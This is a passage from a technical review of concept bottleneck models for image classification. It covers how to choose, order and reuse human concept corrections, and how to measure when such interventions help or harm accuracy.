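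- **Expected change in the label:** $s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_0 \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_1 \,\|\, \hat{y})$. Here $\hat{y}_0$ and $\hat{y}_1$ are the label predictions after setting the concept to 0 and to 1, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far each is from the current prediction $\hat{y}$.

An invented example shows how much the order depends on the rule. A model has to tell a raven from a crow with these scores:

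- raven = black wings + 2 × wedge-shaped tail + large − 1.4
- crow = black wings − 2 × wedge-shaped tail − large + 1.4

| Concept | Predicted value | Uncertainty (bits) | Weight in the label | Expected change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Wedge-shaped tail | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

Ranking the concepts by uncertainty puts black wings first and the tail last, while ranking them by expected change reverses that order. The model initially gives raven a 20% probability. Correcting black wings leaves it at 20% because both class scores change equally. Correcting the tail raises it to 86% if the tail is wedge-shaped.

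The weight rule also starts with black wings, because it adds up the weights for both classes without checking whether they cancel. Another weakness is that it multiplies by the predicted value, so a bone spur the model missed gets a score near zero.

Halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with 22 concepts, expected change did best, but its lead over random order was smaller than on birds. About 29% error remained on SkinCon even after every concept was set to its true value.

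The birds' per-species labels explain much of the first result. When Shin and colleagues went back to per-photograph labels, correcting concepts in random order or by uncertainty did not reduce the error. On artificial data with very noisy inputs, choosing concepts by uncertainty also lost its advantage, probably because uncertainty no longer indicated where the model was wrong.

A further rule picks the concept whose correction should most reduce uncertainty about the label. Its score should be

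$$s_i = H(\hat{y}) - (1-\hat{c}_i)\, H(\hat{y}_0) - \hat{c}_i\, H(\hat{y}_1)$$

The paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concepts first. The rule ranged from worse than random to the best available, depending on how many classes had similar concepts. A builder should therefore compare several rules on validation data that has labels for each image.

Every usable rule overlooks concepts that the model is wrongly confident are absent, because both their uncertainty and expected change are low. Choosing the concept with the largest actual error did very well in the tests, but it requires the true values. People can notice confident mistakes, so the interface should let them correct any concept, not only the suggested one.

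### Taking the cost into account

Calculating the expected change for $k$ concepts takes $2k + 2$ passes through the label predictor. For 112 bird concepts, that is 226 passes of about 0.03 milliseconds each, or about 7 milliseconds in all. The crowdworkers who labelled the birds took about 0.7 seconds per concept, so the person's time matters far more than computing time.

That time also varies between concepts. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a rule called CooP that subtracts the cost $q_i$ of each answer:

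$$s_i = \alpha\, H(\hat{c}_i) + \beta\, \big| \mathbb{E}_v[p(k \mid c_i = v)] - p(k) \big| - \gamma\, q_i$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability of the class the model currently predicts, and the expectation is over the concept's possible values $v$. The builder scales the three parts to the same range and tunes the weights on validation data.

The middle term can understate a concept's influence because increases and decreases cancel out. In the raven example, marking the tail as absent raises the probability of crow from 80% to 90%, and marking it as present lowers it to 14%. The model gives these two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the weighted average is 75%, and CooP counts a change of only 5 points. Averaging the sizes of the two changes with the same weights would give 21 points.

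For chest x-rays, experts helped set the costs at 1 for concepts that are easy to label, such as a fracture, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for those that need a radiologist. CooP gave better results for the same total cost when it used these figures than when it ignored them. But the label to be predicted was "no finding", which follows almost directly from the findings used as concepts, so the task is unusually easy to solve with corrections.

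The size of CooP's advantage is unclear. The paper's abstract reports gains of 5–10% over competing methods after five corrections, while its results section reports gains of 20–25% over any fixed order after the same number.

### Learning the order during training

CooP works with an already trained model. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) instead train the selection policy together with a concept embedding model, which they call IntCEM.

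At each training step, the procedure gives a random quarter of the concepts their true values and then makes up to six more corrections, which the policy chooses. The policy learns to imitate an oracle that knows the right answer and always picks the concept whose correction most raises its probability. The label loss counts predictions from before and after these $T$ corrections:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} + \gamma^T L_{\text{after}}}{1 + \gamma^T}$$

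With the usual $\gamma = 1.1$, an error made after six corrections counts 1.8 times as much as one made before any. This weighting pushes the model to improve as it receives more corrections, which the random interventions in an ordinary CEM don't do.

On bird and face images, correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised IntCEM's accuracy by about 10%. After many random corrections, IntCEM did better than an ordinary CEM with corrections chosen by the oracle. IntCEM's learned policy chose concepts at least as well as CooP and took as little as half the time.

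Training for rapid gains has drawbacks. At the setting that most favoured rapid gains, the average ROC-AUC for bird concepts was 89.6%, compared with 94.5% for the CEM. The researchers also detected more leakage than in CBMs and CEMs, and they warn that a model this responsive to corrections also responds to malicious ones.

### Asking from the top down

A concept hierarchy can reduce the number of concepts a person has to check, without any learned policy. Suppose there are eight parent concepts, such as "vegetables", with six children each, and two of the parents are present. A person who checks every child answers 48 questions. Starting with the parents takes 8 questions, and checking the children of the two that are present adds 12, for a total of 20.

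The top-down order saves fewer questions as more parents are present. If $m$ of the $P$ parents are present and each parent has $k$ children, it takes $P + mk$ questions instead of $Pk$. In this example, it starts to take more questions when seven parents are present, with 50 instead of 48.

The drawback is that wrongly marking a parent concept "absent" hides its six children. In the crowdworker test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people given a list of eight concepts recognised 72% of those present. At that rate, if misses are independent, someone would find both parents only about half the time.

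A builder can reduce this risk by comparing the person's answer with the model's predictions. If a person marks vegetables as absent but the model gives onions a probability of 0.9, the interface should ask about onions before hiding the other vegetables. This adds one question and catches cases where the person missed something the model detected.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a time budget. CooP stops when its next choice would exceed the budget, even if a concept that takes less time to correct would still fit. Skipping to the next concept that fits would use the remaining time better.

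*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the benefit of corrections levels off on bird data. When the expected-change rule chose which concept groups to correct, correcting 10 of the 28 gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and corrections after the nineteenth added almost nothing.

A builder can also stop when no single remaining correction would change the predicted class. The expected-change rule already calculates the predictions needed to check this. If someone confirms that the tail in the raven example isn't wedge-shaped, even marking the bird as large leaves crow at 69%, so there is little reason to continue. Stopping here saves time, but two or more corrections together might still change the answer. Stopping partway is also risky because correcting only some of the concepts can increase the error.

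### Updating the other concepts

People need to answer fewer questions if each answer also updates related concepts. Some hierarchical models do this with fixed rules. A HiCEM sets a sub-concept's siblings to absent, and in the model by Uyterlinde and colleagues, suppressing a concept also suppresses the more specific concepts below it. Other models learn from the data which concepts occur together.

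Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, predict a joint normal distribution over the concepts' unbounded scores. It has a mean $\mu_i$ for each concept and a covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ for each pair. When a person changes the score of concept $i$ from $\mu_i$ to $\eta_i'$, the mean for concept $j$ becomes

$$\bar{\mu}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\, (\eta_i' - \mu_i)$$

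The size of this update depends on the new score. The old percentile rule can move the score in the wrong direction. If the model already gives "yellow body" a score above the 95th percentile, confirming the concept lowers its score and makes "yellow crown" less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the score in the correct direction, to the edge of a 99% confidence region. For one concept, that is 2.58 standard deviations from the predicted mean.

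Suppose "yellow body" has a score of −1 and "yellow crown" a score of −0.5, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Marking the body as yellow moves its score to 1.58, an increase of 2.58. The crown's score then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 ≈ 2.06, to 1.56, which raises its probability from about 38% to 83%. The label predictor receives exactly 1 for the body and values drawn from the updated distribution for the other concepts.

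In simulations, this model gained more from the first few corrections than hard CBMs, CEMs and autoregressive CBMs. It ran as fast as a hard CBM, while the autoregressive CBM took 15 times as long. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, so 892 concepts need almost 800,000 entries. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the covariance to an already trained CBM, which also made corrections more effective.

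Realignment is a more flexible alternative. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a small network that takes the current concept values, including any human corrections, and predicts better values for the rest while keeping the corrections fixed. The builder can add this network to a trained CBM or CEM without changing the original model.

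On birds, a CBM with realignment reached its highest accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 groups of corrections, rather than the 24 needed without realignment. On AwA2, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. The selection rule must also use the updated values. Otherwise, it keeps choosing concepts that earlier corrections have settled. Singhi and colleagues also found that the network worked best with the selection rule used to train it.

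These savings may not carry over to other data. Over the whole series of corrections, realignment reduced the concept loss by 53% on birds and 73% on AwA2, but by only 4% on faces. The first two datasets label concepts by class, so a few corrections can reveal the class and with it every other concept. The researchers attribute the weak result on faces to the small number of concepts and their noisy labels, which may also contribute.

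An interface should show which concept values a person set and which the model inferred, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a checked value.

### Reusing past corrections

A correction normally affects only one image, so a person may have to fix the same mistake again in later images. The model by Steinmann and colleagues keeps a memory of mistakes and their corrections. For each new image, it finds the stored mistake whose internal vector in the concept encoder is closest to the new image's. If the distance is below a threshold, the model applies the stored correction. The builder chooses the largest threshold that doesn't reduce label accuracy.

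The table shows label accuracy after simulated corrections. In the bird test, the researchers stored corrections for the test photographs and then applied them to blurred or otherwise altered copies. In the digit tasks, the label is whether a digit is odd or even.

| Task | No memory | With memory | Fine-tuned on the same corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
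| Digits, with very few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks. But people can inspect a memory and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong, which isn't possible after fine-tuning.

Copying a correction also assumes that similar images have the same concept values. This is reasonable for two versions of one photograph, but not for two knees that look alike when only one has a bone spur. For such images, it is safer to use the memory only to flag likely mistakes. On bird data with misleading coloured patches, the memory detected wrong predictions with a ROC-AUC of 85%, compared with 77% for the model's confidence.

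### Deciding when to call an expert

All these rules can recommend a concept on which the expert is less reliable than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the expert's mistakes into account. Their model can output "defer" instead of a value for any concept or for the label, in which case the expert supplies it. Training compares the expert's recorded answers with the truth and adds a cost $\lambda$ for each deferral. Ideally, the model defers when

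$$P(\text{expert wrong}) + \lambda < P(\text{model wrong})$$

If the model has a 30% chance of misjudging a bill shape and the expert has a 15% chance, deferring is worthwhile at $\lambda = 0.1$ but not at $\lambda = 0.2$.

One test used CIFAR-10H, which records the classes people chose for each photograph. The researchers assumed that the expert knew every concept. With no deferral cost, the system classified 98.4% of images correctly, and the model supplied the class itself for about 82% of them. Deferring only on concepts gave 90.7%, so much of the gain came from people naming the class. This helps when the concepts can't separate two classes, such as deer and cats, but it doesn't correct any concepts.

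On birds, the simulated expert made mistakes on concepts but always identified the species correctly. Deferring to it on concepts gave no clear advantage over deferring on the species alone. When the penalty for deferring was low, accuracy was close to 100% only because the expert named nearly every bird.

The method needs examples of the expert's answers before deployment, so it would need new training data for a new expert with different strengths. It also treats all concepts as independent and equally costly. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds the option for the model and the person to decide together.

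### Correcting an ordinary network

A builder who already has an accurate network may not want to replace it with a CBM. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how to intervene on concepts in the existing network, using only a small validation set with concept labels. The builder trains a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's internal activations. To apply a correction, an optimiser changes the activations as little as possible until the probe's output matches the corrected value, and the rest of the network then recalculates the label.

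The probe may detect a concept that the network doesn't use, in which case correcting that concept changes little. The paper therefore measures "intervenability", the improvement in the label prediction after corrections, and fine-tunes the network to increase it. On chest x-rays, networks fine-tuned this way responded better to simulated corrections than CBMs did.

In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues instead change the network permanently. They fit a CBM to imitate the network's predictions for classes it often confuses, set the most harmful concept weights to zero and train the network to match the corrected CBM. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points on average across five datasets, and by 2.6 at most. An algorithm selects the weights without human input, so these gains don't show how well a person could correct the network.

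## Measuring whether corrections help or harm

Every rule for choosing corrections assumes that a true concept value improves the answer, or at least doesn't make it worse. This assumption can fail even in a model without leakage. A builder can test it by simulating corrections, but the usual ways of summarising the results can hide cases where corrections make the answer worse. All the corrections below come from dataset labels or from software, even where a paper calls them human interventions.

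### Drawing and reading an intervention curve

An intervention curve plots the accuracy of a model's final predictions against the number of concepts corrected. To draw one, a builder takes test images with concept labels and chooses the order in which to correct the concepts. At each step, the builder sets the next concept in every image to its labeled value, reruns the prediction from the concepts, and plots the resulting accuracy. Repeating this with several orders and training runs shows how much the curve depends on chance.

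Curves from different papers are hard to compare because researchers draw them differently. Galliamov and colleagues correct groups of concepts in random order and plot accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* plots error against the percentage of concepts corrected, so the curve falls when corrections help. It has one curve for corrections made in random order and another for corrections that start with the least confident predictions. A curve may therefore be steep because the groups are large or the order is good, rather than because the model is better.

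The left end of the curve shows how well the model does without corrections, and the first few steps show what a user with time for only a few corrections would gain. The right end shows how well the label predictor does when given the true value of every concept. The ranking of models can change as more concepts are corrected. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests, hard CBMs started far behind and improved slowly at first, but reached high accuracy once most concepts were correct.

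Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar crossover with their robot images. Their concept encoder was no better than guessing at detecting whether a robot had knees, so forcing the label predictor to ignore this concept raised accuracy before any correction. But this concept was also the one that most often needed correcting. With the restriction, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without it, and the unrestricted model ended up more accurate.

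The plot should also have a horizontal line for an ordinary network, which needs no corrections. On the robots, a CBM with an incomplete set of 12 concepts rose from 77.6% to 85.7% when the researchers corrected everything, but the ordinary network reached about 88%. With the seven concepts that determine the label, the corrected CBM reached 92.0%, beating the ordinary network, so the corrections were worth making.

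### What the endpoint and the average hide

Skirzyński and colleagues also drew curves for Derm7pt, a set of skin images that clinicians labelled with seven visible signs used to diagnose melanoma. One CBM learned from the clinicians' labels, and a label-free CBM learned from CLIP's scores. In both cases, the corrections came from the clinicians' labels.

| Concepts from | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | All |
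|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 68.8% |

The label-free model scores only 0.9 points lower after all the corrections than before any, but a user who stopped after two corrections would have a model 9.7 points worse than at the start.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the area under the curve to measure how well a model responds to corrections, but this area also depends on the model's accuracy before any corrections. On photographs of 25 bird species, the label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5% as Skirzyński and colleagues corrected its concepts, while the CBM trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Averaged over the four points they measured, the model that corrections made worse scores 74%, and the one they improved scores 49%. Subtracting the starting accuracy from every point before averaging would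 fix this.

Average accuracy can hide a group of images that corrections don't help. With every concept corrected, the CBM with 12 robot concepts correctly classified 92% of the robots whose foot shapes its concepts cover, but only 77% of the rest.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the work people put in. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second task in which a model checks Sudoku boards and passes the uncertain ones to a person. They define the work saved as the share of boards the model handles alone minus the average share of concepts the person has to check. For one model on blurry boards, simulating a check of every concept on the uncertain boards raised the share it could label from 39.6% to 66.3%. But the work saved fell from 39.6% to 26.5%, although the second figure has a standard error of almost 15 points.

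### Intervention harm

Verghese and colleagues define harm by comparing the model's expected loss before and after a correction. Let $S$ be the set of corrected concepts, $\hat{c}^{(S)}$ the concept values after those corrections, and $z$ the output of the side channel, if the model has one. The expected loss and the harm are

$$R_S = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\hat{c}^{(S)}, z))\big], \qquad \eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

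where $R_\varnothing$ is the loss with no corrections. The corrections in $S$ are harmful if $\eta(S)$ is above zero. Full harm, which Verghese and colleagues also call endpoint harm, is the value when $S$ contains every concept. Partial harm is the value for any smaller set, and it matters more in practice because few users check everything.

A small example shows how partial harm arises without leakage. The correct answer is yes if $2a - 2b + 0.5$ is above 0, and the label predictor has learned exactly this rule. For one image, the true values of $a$ and $b$ are both 0, but the concept encoder predicts 0.9 for both. In the table, the probability of yes is the sigmoid of $2a - 2b + 0.5$, and the loss is $-\ln$ of that probability.

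| Corrected | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Answer | Probability of yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 0.47 |
| Only $a$ | 0 | 0.9 | −1.3 | No | 21% | 1.54 |
| Only $b$ | 0.9 | 0 | 2.3 | Yes | 91% | 0.10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 0.47 |

The answer is right at first, becomes wrong when someone corrects only $a$, and is right again when both values are correct. The two original errors cancelled out, and correcting $a$ left nothing to offset the error in $b$. For this image, correcting only $a$ raises the loss by 1.07, correcting only $b$ lowers it by 0.38, and correcting both leaves it unchanged. An intervention curve that starts with $b$ would not show the problem.

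Errors are likely to cancel like this when they share a cause, such as a dark photograph that raises both predictions. Correcting related concepts together, or updating one when somebody corrects the other, reduces the risk.

Because $\eta$ is an average over images, it can be zero or negative even when some answers get worse. If most images had an error only in $a$, correcting $a$ would help overall but still turn this image's right answer into a wrong one. A builder therefore also needs to count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

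### Why benign leakage doesn't prevent harm

Leakage can also make corrections fail, even when it meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions of sufficiency (the side channel holds what the named concepts miss) and localisation (a concept's information stays in the part that a correction changes). Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still get much worse when someone corrects its concepts.

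The proof constructs such a model. In an invented example of the construction, a bone spur adds 1 point to a medical score and a fracture adds 10, but only the spur is a named concept. The side channel stores 0 if the model's values for spur and fracture match and 1 if they differ. The label predictor works out the fracture value from this number and the spur value.

Suppose a patient has a spur but no fracture, so the true score is 1, and the model misses the spur. Its values for spur and fracture are both 0, so the side channel stores 0 for "match". The label predictor treats the fracture as absent and predicts 0, which is off by 1. A doctor then corrects the spur to 1. The side channel still indicates a match, so the label predictor now treats the fracture as present too and predicts 11. The error grows from 1 to 10 even though the correction was right.

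In general, let $c$ and $u$ be the true values of the named and the missing concept, both equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $b > 1$ be the weight of the missing one. With $\oplus$ for "differs from", the label, the side channel and the label predictor are

$$y = c + b\,u, \qquad z = \hat{c} \oplus u, \qquad f(c, z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z)$$

If the model gets the named concept wrong with probability $p$, its expected squared error is $p$ before the correction and $b^2 p$ after it, so the harm is $(b^2 - 1)p$. With $p$ = 1% and $b$ = 10, the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

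Localisation holds because the side channel alone reveals nothing about the named concept, so information about the concept stays where a correction can change it. The side channel falls short of sufficiency only because the model occasionally makes mistakes. When $p$ is 1%, the gap is about 0.08 bits. Reducing $p$ brings the gap arbitrarily close to zero, and a large enough $b$ then makes the harm exceed any limit.

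The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that harm is usually large. The harm in this construction grows without limit only because the label's scale grows with $b$. Relative to the variance of the label, it never exceeds $4p$, or 4% when the model makes one mistake in a hundred. A trained network may never learn such an awkward code. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't make a model correctable, since correctability also depends on how the label predictor uses the information.

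### Penalising harmful steps

The loss $L_{\text{int}}$, which trains a model with every concept set to its true value, would penalise the model in the medical example. But it only covers full correction. In the example with $a$ and $b$, full correction does no harm, so $L_{\text{int}}$ has no reason to change anything. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for the steps in between:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

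Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss on one training image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if correcting $i$ doesn't raise the loss. Because the maximum applies to each image separately, a lower loss on one image can't offset a higher loss on another.

There are too many possible steps to check, so each training batch uses a random sample of them. The procedure picks how many concepts are already correct, puts the concepts in random order, and measures the effect of correcting the next one. Sampling five steps per batch gave most of the benefit.

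The penalty $L_{\text{mono}}$ can change the label predictor and the side channel, but not the concept predictions directly. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making those predictions worse. When Verghese and colleagues let the penalty change concept predictions directly on artificial data, concept error rose significantly.

A possible drawback of $L_{\text{mono}}$ is that it also penalises a correct label predictor. In the example with $a$ and $b$, correcting $a$ after $b$ raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.47, so even this order incurs a penalty, although the answer stays right throughout. The label predictor can reduce the penalty by relying less on both concepts, which moves it away from the true rule. Anyone who uses $L_{\text{mono}}$ should check that accuracy doesn't fall when every concept is set to its true value.

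Verghese and colleagues first tested the two losses on artificial data with five named concepts, which let them measure all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful combination. $L_{\text{int}}$ made correcting all five concepts helpful, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%, while $L_{\text{mono}}$ alone was less effective against harm from full correction.

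When the label depended more on unnamed concepts, the full harm was greater and more correction orders were harmful. The largest partial harm didn't increase, so a more complete concept set wouldn't necessarily remove the worst partial corrections.

### The bird experiment with 512 orders

For the test on CUB, Verghese and colleagues built 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the 312 original attributes. They used labels for each photograph instead of the usual species-level labels, which makes the test stricter. To measure how incomplete each set was, they trained a classifier on the true values of its concepts and divided the classifier's loss by that of a model that predicts species only from how common each one is. The ratios ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best set left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species.

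For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed values: one with neither loss, one with only $L_{\text{int}}$ and one with both. Fifty concepts allow about $10^{15}$ combinations of corrections, so they sampled 512 random orders and used the same ones for all three models. They measured harm on 2,374 test photographs.

Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the expected loss by 0.0198 on average. With $L_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the expected loss by 0.0019. The table shows the intermediate results.

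| Measure | $L_{\text{int}}$ alone | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over the concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species right, no corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The model with neither loss identified 77.94% of the birds and had a concept error of 0.141. The two losses therefore did not reduce label accuracy here, but they made the concept predictions slightly worse.

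The harm behind the 91.2% figure is small. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any of its 49 intermediate states. The largest rise, 0.0054, corresponds to the probability of the right species falling from 60% to about 59.7%. Because the threshold is so low and the number of photographs is finite, chance alone would also push some harmless states above it.

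The figures still show that a model can pass the test after all the corrections but fail it after only some of them, and that $L_{\text{mono}}$ makes these failures rarer and smaller. They don't show how many photographs went from right to wrong, because gains on some offset losses on others. The corrections were also made in random orders, so a builder should measure harm for the orders that the interface will actually suggest, with a threshold for harm large enough to matter to the user.

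### When the images change

A model that responds well to corrections on its test set may stop doing so when the images change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added slight random noise to bird photographs and simulated corrections on an incomplete set of concepts. With every concept in that set at its true value, a CEM was still much less accurate on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones, while a plain CBM was equally accurate on both.

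A correction in a plain CBM sets the concept to a fixed number. In a CEM, it selects a vector computed from the noisy photograph, so any distortion still reaches the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It can affect any model with a side channel that stays active during a correction.

Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for corrections. It requires that a model with some concepts corrected be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only the true values of those concepts, whatever the source of the images. A builder can approximate that classifier by training a simple one on, say, the ten concepts users correct most often. If the CBM with those ten corrected is less accurate than the simple classifier on images from a new scanner, its other inputs are lowering its accuracy overall.

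This standard conflicts with the reason for having a side channel, which is to supply what the concepts lack. Their solution, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors that are the same for every image, and adds an image-specific part $r_i(x)$ whose weight depends on the model's certainty:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

$H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image-specific part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This helps because the CEM's concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy photographs, so a correction on a strange image has nearly the same effect as in a plain CBM.

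Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both normal and altered images, with and without corrections. The method depends on the model becoming less certain when the images change. If a new scanner makes the concept encoder confidently wrong, the misleading part remains. Each new source of images therefore still needs its own curve.

### Counting the right answers that corrections break

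Uyterlinde and colleagues test corrections only on misclassified images, so their test can't show how many correct predictions the corrections would make wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results for every test image, which show how much this matters.

The model in that paper compares an image's concept scores with those of each class name, and uses the five concepts that contribute most. The table shows the effect of raising scores by different amounts for concepts labelled as present. Each amount is a multiple of a typical high score (the 90th percentile of the positive scores).

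| Increase | Birds: errors fixed | Birds: right answers broken | Birds: accuracy | ImageNet: errors fixed | ImageNet: right answers broken | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | – | – | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 9.9% | 83.2% | 41.1% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 61.1% | 17.8% | 77.2% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 24.5% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 77.3% |

On misclassified ImageNet images alone, the largest increase looks best because it fixes the most errors. Over all the images, it makes the model worse than it is with no corrections. Even the best setting on birds, with a net gain of 6.7 points, fixed errors on about 830 photographs but caused new ones on about 440.

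The paper also reports a test that replaced every score with its 0 or 1 label, the standard form of concept intervention. Accuracy fell to 58.6% on birds and 49.4% on ImageNet, probably because the labels miss many concepts that are present and the model was not trained on such inputs. For any form of correction, a builder should choose the strength on validation data and report the result on separate test images.

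### Mismatched concepts and hints about the class

A correction can also improve accuracy just by changing the concept values, regardless of what the concepts mean. To test this, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled the link between labels and concepts, so that each image had as many "present" concepts as before, but the wrong ones. Accuracy was 53.5% on birds and 81.1% on ImageNet with the shuffled labels, compared with 83.2% and 87.1% with the real ones, so it matters which concepts the correction raises.

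The gap of nearly 30 points on birds overstates the benefit of the real labels, though. The uncorrected model was already at 76.5%, so most of the gap comes from the damage that wrong concepts do.

The control also can't show whether the labels describe the image or reveal its class. The paper's training labels come from an object detector that searched each photograph only for concepts on the list of its true class. In a photograph of a goldfish, the detector searched for "orange fins" but not for "striped fur". If the test labels were made the same way, a "present" label reveals that the concept is on the true class's list. Shuffling removes both this hint and the concept's meaning, so the drop would occur under either explanation.

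Another result in the paper suggests that the hint has a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers deleted the scores of all concepts outside the true class's list, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%. This achieved almost the whole gain from the simulated corrections without checking whether any concept was in the image. The same deletion slightly lowered accuracy in a model whose training ignored the concepts that the detector hadn't searched for, so the training labels had probably taught the first model to treat those concepts as evidence against the class.

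In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use corrections that reveal the class more directly. They use a vision-language model to write several captions for each image, remove class names, and train a text classifier on the captions alone. To test corrections, they took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added a phrase to every caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs.

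The phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the image's true class. The ranking measures how much a class's score falls when a phrase is deleted, so the test adds the words that most strongly favour the right answer, whether or not they describe the image. Someone who could choose the phrase this way would already know the class. The experiment also has no control that adds phrases from other classes. It shows that the classifier responds to edited text, but not that a person describing the image more accurately would improve the answer. Testing on the hardest classes also leaves more room for improvement than testing on the whole dataset would.

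Such tests would be fairer if the person or tool labelling the images checked for every concept on the list without knowing the class. The builder can also add a control that gives each image the concept labels of another image from the same class. If those labels help as much as the image's own, the benefit comes from knowing the class. CUB's species-level labels are identical for every image in a class, so this control needs labels made for each photograph.

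### Separating the new value from the act of replacing it

Overwriting concepts with the model's own rounded predictions is one of the tests for leakage, and it also shows the effect of replacement alone. The table compares this with writing in the true values, for Skirzyński and colleagues' models with the seven concepts that determine the label. Each figure is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they corrected.

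| Model | Own rounded predictions | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Energy-based CBM | −11.2 | −1.6 |

The CEM's accuracy rises when concepts are set to their true values, so an ordinary intervention curve would show no problem. In the control, however, confirming the model's predictions without changing them lowers accuracy by 16 points. Lost information about uncertainty may explain part of the drop, but a user would still see the model get worse when they agree with it.

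*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that uses its concepts should improve when given correct concept values and get worse when given wrong ones. On birds, LDCBM gained more than a CEM from correct values and lost more from entirely wrong ones. If neither kind of correction had much effect, the label predictor would probably be getting its information elsewhere. A large drop from wrong values confirms that the answer depends on the concepts, but it also means that a careless user can do more damage.

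The effect of wrong corrections depends on which concepts they fall on, as well as how many there are. Skirzyński and colleagues' simulated expert helped the CBM more than their language model did, although both gave the right value about 80% of the time. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, but the language model was just guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the language model helped more than the expert. A simulation with evenly spread errors will therefore overestimate how much corrections help if people struggle with the same concepts as the CBM.

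### What to report

A report on an intervention test should contain enough detail for a reader to rule out the problems above:

- Where the corrected values come from: people, labels for each image, labels for each class, or software. For software, state whether it knew the true class.
- The order of correction, whether it covers single concepts or groups, and the exact number or vector that replaces each prediction.
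- The whole intervention curve with its spread over orders and training runs, and a line for an ordinary network.
- The number of wrong answers fixed and right answers broken among all test images, after as many corrections as a user will have time for.
- Full harm and the largest partial harm, with confidence intervals and a threshold for what counts as harmful.
- The results of three controls: the model's own rounded predictions, mismatched concepts, and labels from another image of the same class.
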